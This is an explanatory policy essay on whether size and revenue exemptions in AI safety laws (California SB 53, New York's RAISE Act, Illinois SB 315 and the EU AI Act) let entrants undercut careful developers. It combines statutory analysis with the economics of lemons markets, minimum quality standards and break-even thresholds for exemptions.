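# Do Lighter Rules for New Entrants Weaken AI Safety? Theory, Evidence and Policy

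## How lighter rules for new firms could weaken safety

Safety regulation requires firms to test, report, document or limit their products to prevent harm, but it rarely applies equally to all firms. Legislatures exempt small businesses from many duties, governments sometimes open a protected market to newcomers, and firms look for a legal form or country where the usual duties do not apply. Similarly, several artificial intelligence (AI) laws apply only to the largest developers.

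People disagree about how lighter rules for new firms affect safety. One view is that firms with lower safety costs can undercut more careful competitors, which must then lower their standards or lose business. The opposing view is that strict rules for everyone mainly benefit established companies, which can afford to comply, and do little for the public.

Much of the confusion comes from treating "new" and "small" as the same thing. An entrant is a firm new to a market, whatever its size or funding, and an incumbent is a firm already established there. A startup with billions of dollars from investors is an entrant, while a forty-year-old family business is a small incumbent. A safety requirement is a legal duty to test, report, document or limit a product to prevent harm. Its compliance cost is the money, time or product performance a firm gives up to meet it.

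### The claim in six links

A street might have two dry cleaners. A rule requires the older shop to use a sealed machine and a filter, which keep solvent vapour out of the flats upstairs. The newer shop employs too few people for the rule to apply, so its owner buys a cheap, leaky machine and charges less per shirt. Because both shops clean shirts equally well, customers gradually switch to the newer one, and the older shop's owner has to decide how long to keep paying for filters.

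The argument that lighter rules weaken safety turns this story into a chain:

1. The duty costs something. For the dry cleaner it costs a better machine. For an AI developer it may cost months of testing before release, or a model that declines some requests that customers would pay to have answered.
2. The entrant avoids that cost, because the law exempts it or because nobody enforces the law against it.
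3. Buyers cannot see the safety difference, or do not pay for it.
4. The entrant gains customers, through a lower price, an earlier release or a less restricted product.
5. The careful firm cuts its safety, shrinks or leaves the market.
6. Lawmakers lower the general standard, for instance because the firms still under the old rule complain that it is ruining them.

Links 1 to 4 are enough to move business towards the leakier shop, even if the older owner leaves the filter alone. Links 5 and 6 spread the problem beyond that shop.

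Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, made the first part of the argument in general terms: exempt firms may cause an outsized share of harm, both because no rule restrains them and because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. He also gave a reason why link 2 may hold more firmly for small firms than the statute alone suggests. A firm with few assets cannot pay large damages, and a little-known firm has little reputation to lose, so lawsuits and bad publicity restrain such firms less. Legal Planet (2021), an environmental-law blog, noted that regulators also find small firms harder to police, so these firms comply less often. An entrant can therefore avoid the cost of a duty that legally applies to it.

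Link 3 covers two situations that call for different remedies. In the first, buyers would pay for safety but cannot recognise it, and a reliable label might help. In the second, buyers could recognise it, but the harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, which economists call an externality. A label in a dry cleaner's window, for example, would do little to protect the family upstairs. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, used the standard case of a polluter who weighs only the direct costs and profits of production and ignores the costs to neighbours, so the price is too low and the firm produces too much. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that if frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones, produce large externalities, their developers' incentives diverge from the public's and governments need to oversee them closely. A cyberattack made possible by an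 AI system could harm people who are not customers of the company that built it.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, argues for the AI version of links 4 and 5 in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. He imagines one developer that tests a model for six months and a rival that stops after three, reaches the market first and takes customers. The slower developer then tests its next model for three months, and later models for two and eventually one. In such a race to the bottom, each party lowers its standards because its rivals have done so or because it fears they will. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) uses the term for commercial pressure on the leading AI companies in general. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses it more narrowly,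 for firms that deploy a system too early because the first to market gains an advantage.

In Bores's example, however, both companies face the same law, so the pressure comes from competition and hurry, not from an exemption. Evidence that competing developers cut their testing would support link 5 without showing that lighter rules for entrants caused the cuts. Showing that would require evidence that unequal duties made the pressure worse than equal duties would have.

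Bores also gave a reason to doubt link 1, though probably unintentionally. Defending New York's earlier cybersecurity laws, he wrote that they formalised what responsible companies already did. If an AI safety law does the same, it adds little cost beyond paperwork for a careful developer. The developer's main expense is testing it would have done anyway, and a careless entrant saves that expense whether or not the law exempts it.

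### Four ways to face lighter rules

The most familiar kind of lighter rule is a size exemption, which frees firms below an exemption threshold from a duty. The threshold can be a number of employees, an amount of revenue or, for AI, an amount of computing power. Under tiered regulation, duties increase in steps as the firm or its risk grows. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* lists many American examples of size exemptions, including the Americans with Disabilities Act, which binds only employers with at least 15 workers. Size exemptions help small firms, including old ones, but not new firms that start large.

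A government can also open a closed market, as the United States did when it stopped deciding which airlines could enter which routes. New entrants may face the same safety requirements as everyone else, in which case Link 2 may be missing. Any danger comes from their inexperience or from price competition that reduces every firm's safety budget. An increase in accidents after such an opening would be some evidence about the effects of competition but little evidence about the effects of exemptions.

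Other entrants do the same work as incumbents but under a different legal category. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* gives the example of Uber and similar platforms, which organised their business so that the people doing the work did not count as employees. Shadow banking, which is lending outside the rules for banks, is an older example. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* points out that AI laws and proposals, such as Colorado's AI Act and the EU AI Act, distinguish the company that builds a base model from the companies that deploy it, and attach different conditions to each role. A company that adapts someone else's model may have fewer duties than the company that trained it, even though its product reaches the same users.

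Finally, a firm can operate from or through another jurisdiction. Governments may then change their rules to attract or keep firms, which is called regulatory competition. This can lead to link 6 without links 4 and 5, because lawmakers may lower the standard to attract investment before any careful firm at home has lost a customer. In that case, the race to the bottom is between governments.

Changing category or moving abroad is often regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that it falls under lighter rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) gives tax shelters, shadow banking and companies' moves across borders as examples. A firm can also exploit a size exemption by staying just below the threshold or splitting in two. A firm that would have stayed small anyway is not engaging in arbitrage, and a law written to exempt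 such firms has worked as intended.

### The rival claim

Those who favour lighter rules for small firms point out that part of any compliance cost is fixed, meaning the firm pays it once, however much it sells. Bradford wrote the total cost of a regulation as a fixed part plus a part that grows with size. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of units sold and v the extra cost per unit, the average cost per unit is F/q + v, which falls as the firm sells more.

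Suppose the sealed machine costs each dry cleaner $20,000 a year. That comes to 20 cents a garment for a shop that cleans 100,000 garments a year, but $4 a garment for a shop that cleans 5,000, which may be more than its whole profit on each one. If so, the same rule keeps the small shop out of business and leaves the street with one dry cleaner that can charge what it likes. Yet the small shop would emit only a modest amount of vapour, because it cleans few clothes. On this view, an exemption restores equality between the firms, whereas in the six-link chain it counts as a privilege.

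The same reasoning appears in AI policy. *Certified Safe* (2024), which is sympathetic to regulation, considers a system in which developers would need government approval for their models. It concedes that smaller firms may be unable to afford the process and that companies with many past approvals tend to get through it faster. Dean W. Ball wrote a draft federal statute that applies transparency duties only to the largest AI developers, with the stated aim of not burdening small businesses and startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) went further in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, arguing that many state AI bills impose costly procedures on small developers without meaningfully improving safety. The firm invests in startups and would profit if lawmakers agreed, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

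Incumbents may also want burdensome rules. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. In the classic case, a rule appears to protect consumers but keeps newcomers out. At a June 2026 discussion sponsored by a startup advocacy group, a startup founder accused others of "trying to use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry" (Axios, *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech*).

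Accusations of this kind are hard to prove. By the standard Carpenter and Moss set in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the accuser needs an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Showing that a rule benefits large firms is not enough. Carpenter and Moss also described "corrosive" capture, in which firms get a rule weakened or left unenforced. Incumbents can therefore produce link 6 by themselves, even without a new entrant. For example, an established dry cleaner with connections at city hall might get the filter rule repealed.

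The strongest objection to the argument that lighter rules weaken safety is that the incumbent may not be the more careful firm. An incumbent without competitors may have grown lax, and an entrant may bring a newer, safer machine. Scholars disagree about whether small or large firms generally cause more harm. Bradford contrasts the law professor Richard Pierce, who held that small businesses cause more than their share of the harms that regulation targets, with populists such as Ralph Nader, who blamed big business. If Nader is right about a particular industry, a rule that excludes entrants protects the firms that cause more harm.

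Extending a safety requirement to firms it didn't previously cover would be a fair test of the two claims. If the six-link chain is right, harm per unit should fall and careful firms should stop cutting back their own precautions. If the rival claim is right, entry should fall and prices rise, with little change in harm. Both effects could occur together, in which case the argument depends on how large each one is.

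### Three findings to keep apart

Research could find that entrants are less safe, that incumbents become less safe, or that the whole market becomes less safe. None of these findings implies the others.

Suppose the older dry cleaner leaks 1 gram of solvent per garment and the new one leaks 4 grams. If the new one cleans a tenth of the garments, the average leak is 1.3 grams per garment; if it cleans four tenths, the average is 2.2. The market becomes less safe as the new cleaner's share grows, even though neither business has changed how it operates. Low prices may also persuade people to have more clothes cleaned, which raises the total leak further.

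Suppose the older owner responds to the competition by installing and advertising a better filter, which cuts the leak to half a gram, and keeps nine in ten customers. The average leak is 0.85 grams, lower than before the new shop opened, even though the entrant is as leaky as ever. In a third case, the new shop is as clean as the old one used to be, but the older owner, worried about its prices, starts skipping filter changes. Researchers who compared entrants with incumbents would then find the entrants safer and might miss that the entrants' arrival had caused the damage.

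The average level of care across the market can also be a misleading guide to AI risk. If a single release of a powerful model could cause a catastrophe, the least careful developer able to build such a model may matter more than the average, and its share of sales may hardly matter. Dry cleaners, by contrast, do harm roughly in proportion to the clothes they clean.

Legal texts can establish which firms a duty does not cover, but not what those firms then do. Formal models can show that the causal chain from lighter rules to weaker safety follows from stated assumptions, and which assumption matters most, but not that the assumptions hold. Researchers use them for AI partly because, as *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* observes, testing each possible rule in practice is prohibitive. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause by assigning people at random to different rules,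 but the stakes are small and the setting is simplified. Accident records count real harm, but fuel prices, technology and reporting habits change along with the rules, and serious accidents may be too rare to show a clear trend. Comparing firms that a new rule affected with similar firms that it did not comes closer to identifying a cause, provided the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. Even then, applying a result from trucking or banking to AI requires a reason to expect AI to behave the same way. Carpenter and Moss warned that scholars of regulation can seldom reach the certainty of a randomised trial and must still distinguish association from cause. The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence but also the weakest, because there are few companies, they describe their own motives, and a company that shortens its testing may have felt a rival's pressure or may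 just have learned to test faster.

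## Which AI developers current safety laws cover

The argument that lighter rules weaken safety holds only if an entrant can avoid a cost that its rivals bear. Four enacted laws largely determine whether developers of the most capable AI models can avoid such a cost: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. None of them exempts a developer for being new. The three state laws reduce duties for developers with modest revenue, and the EU law does so for developers of models that took less computing power to train, so a new company can be above or below either threshold.

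### The three state laws

California legislated first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations (FLOP) to train. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

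The bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that amendments then replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The change matters for well-funded startups because they can spend heavily on computing before they have any customers or revenue.

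AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey on the three state laws, groups them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The table lists the duties on each side of the main threshold. A developer whose models all stay at or below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under any of the state laws.

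| Law | Threshold | Duties above it | Duties below it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $500 million annual revenue, for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | The duties below the threshold, plus a published safety framework, published summaries of risk assessments, regular reports to the state on risks from internal use, and an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
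| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | The duties below the threshold, plus the framework, summaries and internal-use reports, a disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | All of California's duties, plus an annual disclosure statement, a fee and an annual independent audit | Same as California, but incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
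| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The duties below the threshold, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; summary of training data. Open-source models need only the last two | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The dates for the states come from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

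A smaller frontier developer's transparency report has to include only the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer could provide all of this without running a safety test. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury.

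Enforcement widens the gap between large and smaller frontier developers, because only large ones face the civil penalties in the three state laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same limits, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue that conceals an incident therefore breaks the law without risking these fines. It could still face remedies under other statutes, which all three laws preserve, and in California an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size.

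The laws don't set a minimum level of safety that large developers must meet in order to sell. Each large developer writes its own framework, describing which dangers it tests for and how it will respond, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. This gives it some reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. A smaller developer can publish an ambitious framework and ignore it without risking that fine, although all three laws forbid it from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

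California's legislators wrote in their findings that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that "large frontier developer" describes "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is a poor measure of a young company's resources. A startup that raises $5 billion from investors and sells nothing can spend $5 billion on training, yet it falls below the law's $500 million revenue threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California still has to make as it implements the law.

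### The EU AI Act

The EU's main duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are.

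The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. A developer that trains efficiently enough to stay below the EU's threshold may therefore still face the full set of duties, but only after the Commission acts. Agencies in California, New York and Illinois have no comparable power to designate individual models below their states' thresholds.

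Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If a developer publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence, Article 53 exempts it from the requirements to prepare technical documentation and to provide information to companies building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models classified as a systemic risk. The state laws have no open-source exemption, and they count putting a frontier model's weights online as deploying it.

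The EU's easier terms for small firms are mostly procedural. Small firms get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out systems under a regulator's supervision, and simpler documentation for high-risk uses such as hiring software. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments, extended several of these terms to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or total assets of up to €129 million. It also delayed the duties on high-risk uses. It did not change the 10^25 FLOP training threshold or remove the systemic-risk duties, and few companies that can afford to train at that scale would qualify as small mid-caps.

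### A developer with $300 million in revenue

Suppose a developer trained one model with 2×10^26 FLOP and earned $300 million in 2027. During 2028, when all four laws are fully in force, it sells access to a new version of the model in the three states and in the EU. It keeps the weights private and has no affiliates. It is a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large frontier developer.

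- In California it must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and tell safety staff about their right to report dangers without retaliation.
- In New York it owes the same report and the same honesty, and has 72 hours to report an incident. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower rules.
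- In Illinois it owes what it owes in California, with New York's 72-hour deadline. It needs no safety framework and no auditor.
- In the EU its model is at 20 times the threshold, so it owes every systemic-risk duty, just as a company with a hundred times its revenue would.

In each state an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

Now suppose its revenue reaches $600 million in 2028. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. California then requires a published framework, summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, a report about every three months on risks from its internal use of its models, and an anonymous channel for safety staff. New York also requires the framework, the summaries and the internal-use reports. The company cannot operate a frontier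 model there until it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois adds its own statement and fee, and requires an annual audit by a firm with no financial stake in the developer. The audit requirement starts 90 days after the developer first qualifies, at the beginning of April 2029. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the Illinois law as the first in America to require such audits.

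In the EU, a developer's turnover affects only its maximum fine, not its list of duties. Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for model developers at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap rises with turnover only above €500 million.

The state exemption therefore relieves this developer of more duties if it doesn't sell in Europe. A developer that sells there already has to evaluate its model and reduce the risks, so the exemption mostly spares it publication, audits and the threat of state fines. Without European sales, it can legally skip the evaluations as well. The revenue test's time lag helps fast-growing entrants most. A company whose revenue grows from $300 million to $5 billion within one year keeps the lighter duties until the following January.

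### Affiliates, fine-tuned models and distilled models

All three state laws define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large technology company can't qualify for the lighter tier by placing its AI work in a new subsidiary, and a developer can't qualify by booking its sales through a sister company. If a large company holds a big stake in a startup without controlling it, the large company's revenue doesn't count, but none of the laws defines control. In the EU, no main duty depends on revenue, so affiliates matter only for the small-firm terms, where the usual EU definition of a small firm includes the staff and turnover of linked companies.

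The affiliate clause covers revenue but not computing power, which leaves a gap when separate companies train and fine-tune a model. The state laws count the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and then fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25 therefore passes the threshold, with a total of 1.1×10^26. If two companies under different ownership each did one of those steps, neither would be a frontier developer in California or New York, because both states define one as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the threshold. Illinois's wording is looser but probably leads to the same result. New York and Illinois define "person" to include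 a group acting in concert, which could cover two companies that split the work on purpose. SB 53's list of definitions has no such clause.

The law is clearer for ordinary customers of AI companies. Companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU also limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would generally treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that is about 6.7×10^25 FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning needs.

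Distillation is a bigger gap. A developer distils a model by training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which passes on some of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. None of the three state laws mentions distillation. A student trained from scratch has its own original training run, so the natural reading is that the teacher's computing power doesn't count. A startup that distils a rival's 3×10^26 FLOP model into a student using 5×10^24 FLOP therefore probably has no duties under any of the three laws. A company that distils its own frontier model remains a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it need not publish a transparency report for the student.

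New York's original bill, S. 6953-B, also covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The 2026 amendments repealed that article, and its replacement doesn't mention distillation. In the EU, recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which would include producing the teacher model's outputs. It doesn't clearly include the teacher's original training, so a distilled model that takes little compute can stay under the 10^25 FLOP threshold and avoid the systemic-risk rules unless the Commission designates it.

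Developers may not be able to exploit these openings profitably. A distilled model is usually less capable than its teacher model, and a company that wants to lead the field will probably need a very large training run of its own. The openings are most useful to a follower that sells nearly the same ability at a lower price, which is the kind of entrant that the argument about lighter rules concerns.

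### Where known developers probably fall

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so working out which ones the laws cover is partly guesswork. The largest developers are the surest cases. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of models whose developers SB 315 covers. Their makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have revenue far above $500 million, as do Google and Meta, and all four have very likely passed 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's xAI is very probably covered too, partly because the affiliate clause counts SpaceX's revenue towards its total.

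The middle tier, frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, may be nearly empty. Its most likely members are startups with large investments and few sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Outsiders don't know whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If it has but releases nothing, it would not have to publish transparency reports, which are due only when a developer deploys a model, or report on risks from internal use, which only large developers must do. It would still have to report incidents, be honest in its statements and, in California and Illinois, protect whistleblowers.

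The states' exemption for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP covers some capable models and some very large companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token puts its training compute at about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is 3% of the states' threshold and a third of the EU's. The same calculation gives about 4.8×10^24 FLOP for the largest open-weight model in the Qwen3 family, released in April 2025 by Alibaba, one of the largest companies in China. Both companies have since released newer models, which may exceed the EU's threshold or even the states'. Mistral, which is based in Paris, probably falls between the two thresholds, so it would have systemic-risk duties in the EU but none in the three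 states.

In 2027, New York and Illinois will start publishing lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Neither state will list smaller frontier developers, and none of the three state laws requires a company to prove that its training stayed below 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 does require California's Department of Technology, when recommending new definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

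## Economic theory of minimum standards and exemptions

If a law exempts some sellers, careless firms displace careful ones only under certain conditions. Economists worked out most of these conditions in studies of used cars, licensed professions and factory pollution, long before anyone applied them to AI.

### When careless sellers drive out careful ones

Bad products can drive out good ones even when buyers would pay for the good ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained this using the example of used cars. An owner knows whether a car is a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price reflects the average car and is too low for the owner of a good one, who keeps it. The average quality on offer then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

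In a dollar version of Akerlof's numerical example, cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly. Each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car should change hands. At a price of $2,000, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody would buy. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars below that would sell, and the average car on offer would be worth $750 to a buyer. Whatever the price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of it to a buyer, so no cars sell. Akerlof therefore counted the loss of honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

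In this example each car's quality is fixed, so good sellers leave the market but nobody becomes less careful. The economist Carl Shapiro studied sellers who can lower their quality and make extra profit until buyers notice. They keep quality up only if good products sell for more than they cost to make, because only then would losing a good reputation reduce their future profits. Suppose lowering quality saves $2 a unit, a seller loses all its customers once they find out, and the interest rate is 10% a year. A profit margin of 20 cents a unit is enough to keep the seller careful if buyers find out after one year, but the margin has to be $1.22 if they take five years.

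Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that when firms compete for customers who can't judge quality before buying, prices can fall too low to make high quality worthwhile. An entrant that charges less could therefore lead careful firms to spend less on safety, even if the same safety requirements apply to everyone. An exemption makes this more likely by lowering the entrant's costs.

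Some forces also protect careful sellers. Akerlof listed guarantees, licences and brand names. Disappointed customers can retaliate against a brand by not buying it again. A new firm usually has no such brand, which makes it harder to win customers with an inferior product. Metrick and Zeckhauser argued that even if only some buyers can recognise quality, a better producer may sell more than a worse one at the same price. They found signs of this among mutual funds and car makers.

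These protections do little when the harm falls on strangers, such as a family living above a dry cleaner. Careless firms then have an advantage even if everyone knows they are careless.

### What a minimum standard changes

A minimum standard bans the worst products, which raises the average quality and therefore the price buyers will pay. Suppose the law in the car example bans the sale of any car worth less than $667 to its owner. At a price of $2,000, the owners of all the other cars would sell, and the average car would be worth $2,000 to a buyer, so trade would resume. The law keeps a third of the cars off the market but recovers eight-ninths of the gains from trade, because the banned cars offered the smallest gains.

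Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) found that quality tends to deteriorate in any market where buyers know less than sellers, and that minimum standards make society better off in some of these markets. Such standards aren't generally the ideal solution, however. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary, they help where quality is cheap to provide, but certification would probably be better still. Certification tells buyers which sellers are good without banning the others. In Shapiro's analysis, even the best minimum standard generally excludes some products that people would like to buy.

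Leland's case for standards also depends on what sellers give up by staying in the market. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that lemons problems are general and that a standard may or may not help. But when he assumed that sellers' opportunity costs decrease, he no longer found that quality would generally be too low or that licensing would always be desirable. He concluded that a lemons problem doesn't by itself justify a minimum standard.

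Leland found that a profession or industry setting its own standard would probably set it too high. In the car example, suppose there are more buyers than cars, and the owners of the best cars can choose the legal minimum. With a minimum of $667, an owner whose car is worth $1,800 to her sells it for $2,000 and gains $200. With a minimum of $1,500, she can sell it for $2,625 and gain $825. But three-quarters of the cars are then illegal to sell, and the market as a whole achieves less than half of the possible gains from trade.

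Kranton's work suggests why society might still tolerate some power of this kind. An industry association that limits entry and punishes careless members can protect the profit margin that makes high quality worthwhile. But limiting entry can also simply make members richer, and a regulator would need evidence from the particular industry to tell which it does.

A standard can also make an industry more competitive. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, considered firms that choose a quality level, pay a fixed cost that rises with quality and then compete on price. Such firms like to sell products of different quality, because similar products lead to price wars. The effects of a standard follow in steps:

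1. The low-quality firm has to improve its product, which brings it closer to the high-quality firm's.
2. The high-quality firm already meets the standard, but it improves its own product to get away from the competition.
3. It can't restore the whole gap, so the firms compete harder on price.
4. Prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every consumer is better off than without the standard.

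Ronnen added that the case for a standard is stronger when a product's quality also benefits other people, and he gave safety products as an example.

This result also suggests that exempting the low-quality firm could remove the standard's whole effect, if the standard directly changes only that firm's choice. Both firms would then return to lower quality, including the careful firm, which would have complied without the law. In this model, the careful firm cuts quality because it no longer needs to stay ahead of an improving rival, so it would do so even if the exempt firm didn't undercut it.

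Ronnen's result depends on how firms compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) assumed that firms choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge, and found that a mild standard makes society worse off. Pezzino studied three firms competing on quantity and found that a standard raises average quality but lowers domestic welfare if all three are domestic. Protecting third parties could still justify a standard in such a market, but regulators couldn't also count on the lower prices that Ronnen predicted.

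### The break-even size for an exemption

Because part of the cost of complying is fixed, a safety requirement may be worthwhile for a large firm and wasteful for a small one, even if both make the same product. Bradford compared the cost of applying a rule to a firm with the harm this would prevent. As before, F is the fixed cost, v the extra cost per unit and q the number of units sold; b is the harm prevented per unit. The rule costs more than it is worth if F + vq is greater than bq. If b is greater than v, this happens when:

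q < F / (b − v)

Suppose a precaution costs $2 a unit and reduces expected harm from $5 a unit to $1, and complying also has a fixed cost of $100,000 a year. The precaution prevents $4 of harm a unit, for a net gain of $2, so a firm has to sell 50,000 units a year before the gain covers the fixed cost.

| Units sold a year | Cost of complying | Harm prevented | Net benefit of applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
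| 10,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | −$80,000 |
| 50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 200,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 |

On these figures, it is efficient to exempt firms that sell fewer than 50,000 units. Fixed costs are often large in practice. Bradford cited an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, about 60% more than larger firms. He warned against relying on any single such study, partly because companies that report their own costs have a political reason to exaggerate them.

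Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, reached a similar conclusion from a model in which the government taxes harmful activity and collecting the tax costs money. If compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off. But as Bradford noted, Brock and Evans also recognized that exemptions can keep inefficient small firms in business and encourage larger ones to stay inefficiently small.

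The threshold also depends on what regulators spend checking who qualifies and on whether small firms might merge to share the fixed cost. Exempting a firm that sells 40,000 units saves $20,000 in the example, so it isn't worth doing if checking the firm's eligibility costs more than that. To illustrate the effect of mergers, Bradford imagined five firms that would each pay 100 to comply and prevent 90 of harm. Merging would cost 50, and the combined firm would pay 350 to comply and prevent 450 of harm, for a net gain of 50. Exempting the five firms would forgo this gain, because they would have no compliance cost to share and so less reason to merge.

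A lighter rule may also be better than no rule. Suppose a simpler precaution has a fixed cost of $10,000, costs $1 a unit and reduces harm per unit from $5 to $3. It is worthwhile for firms that sell more than 10,000 units, and the full precaution becomes the better choice only above 90,000. Bradford pointed out that such tiering can reduce the number of firms that should be completely exempt, but that even the lightest rule has some fixed cost and so isn't worth applying to firms below a certain size.

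### When an exempt entrant takes customers

The break-even calculation is done separately for each firm, so it can leave out the effects of customers moving between firms. Suppose covered firms sell all 100 units in a market, and each unit causes $1 of expected harm, or $100 in total. An exempt entrant then takes 40 of those sales, and its units cause $5 of expected harm each. The covered firms' 60 units now cause $60 of harm and the entrant's 40 cause $200, so the total rises to $260. The entrant saves $80 on precautions, but harm increases by $160, so society loses $80 even though the number of units sold hasn't changed.

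The loss can occur even if the entrant is small enough to qualify for an efficient exemption. In a market 1,000 times larger, the entrant would sell 40,000 units. Complying would cost it $180,000 and prevent $160,000 of harm, so by the break-even test it should be exempt. But if covered firms would otherwise have made those units, they would have paid only $80,000 more for precautions, because they pay the fixed cost anyway. Exempting the entrant therefore saves $80,000 and causes $160,000 of extra harm.

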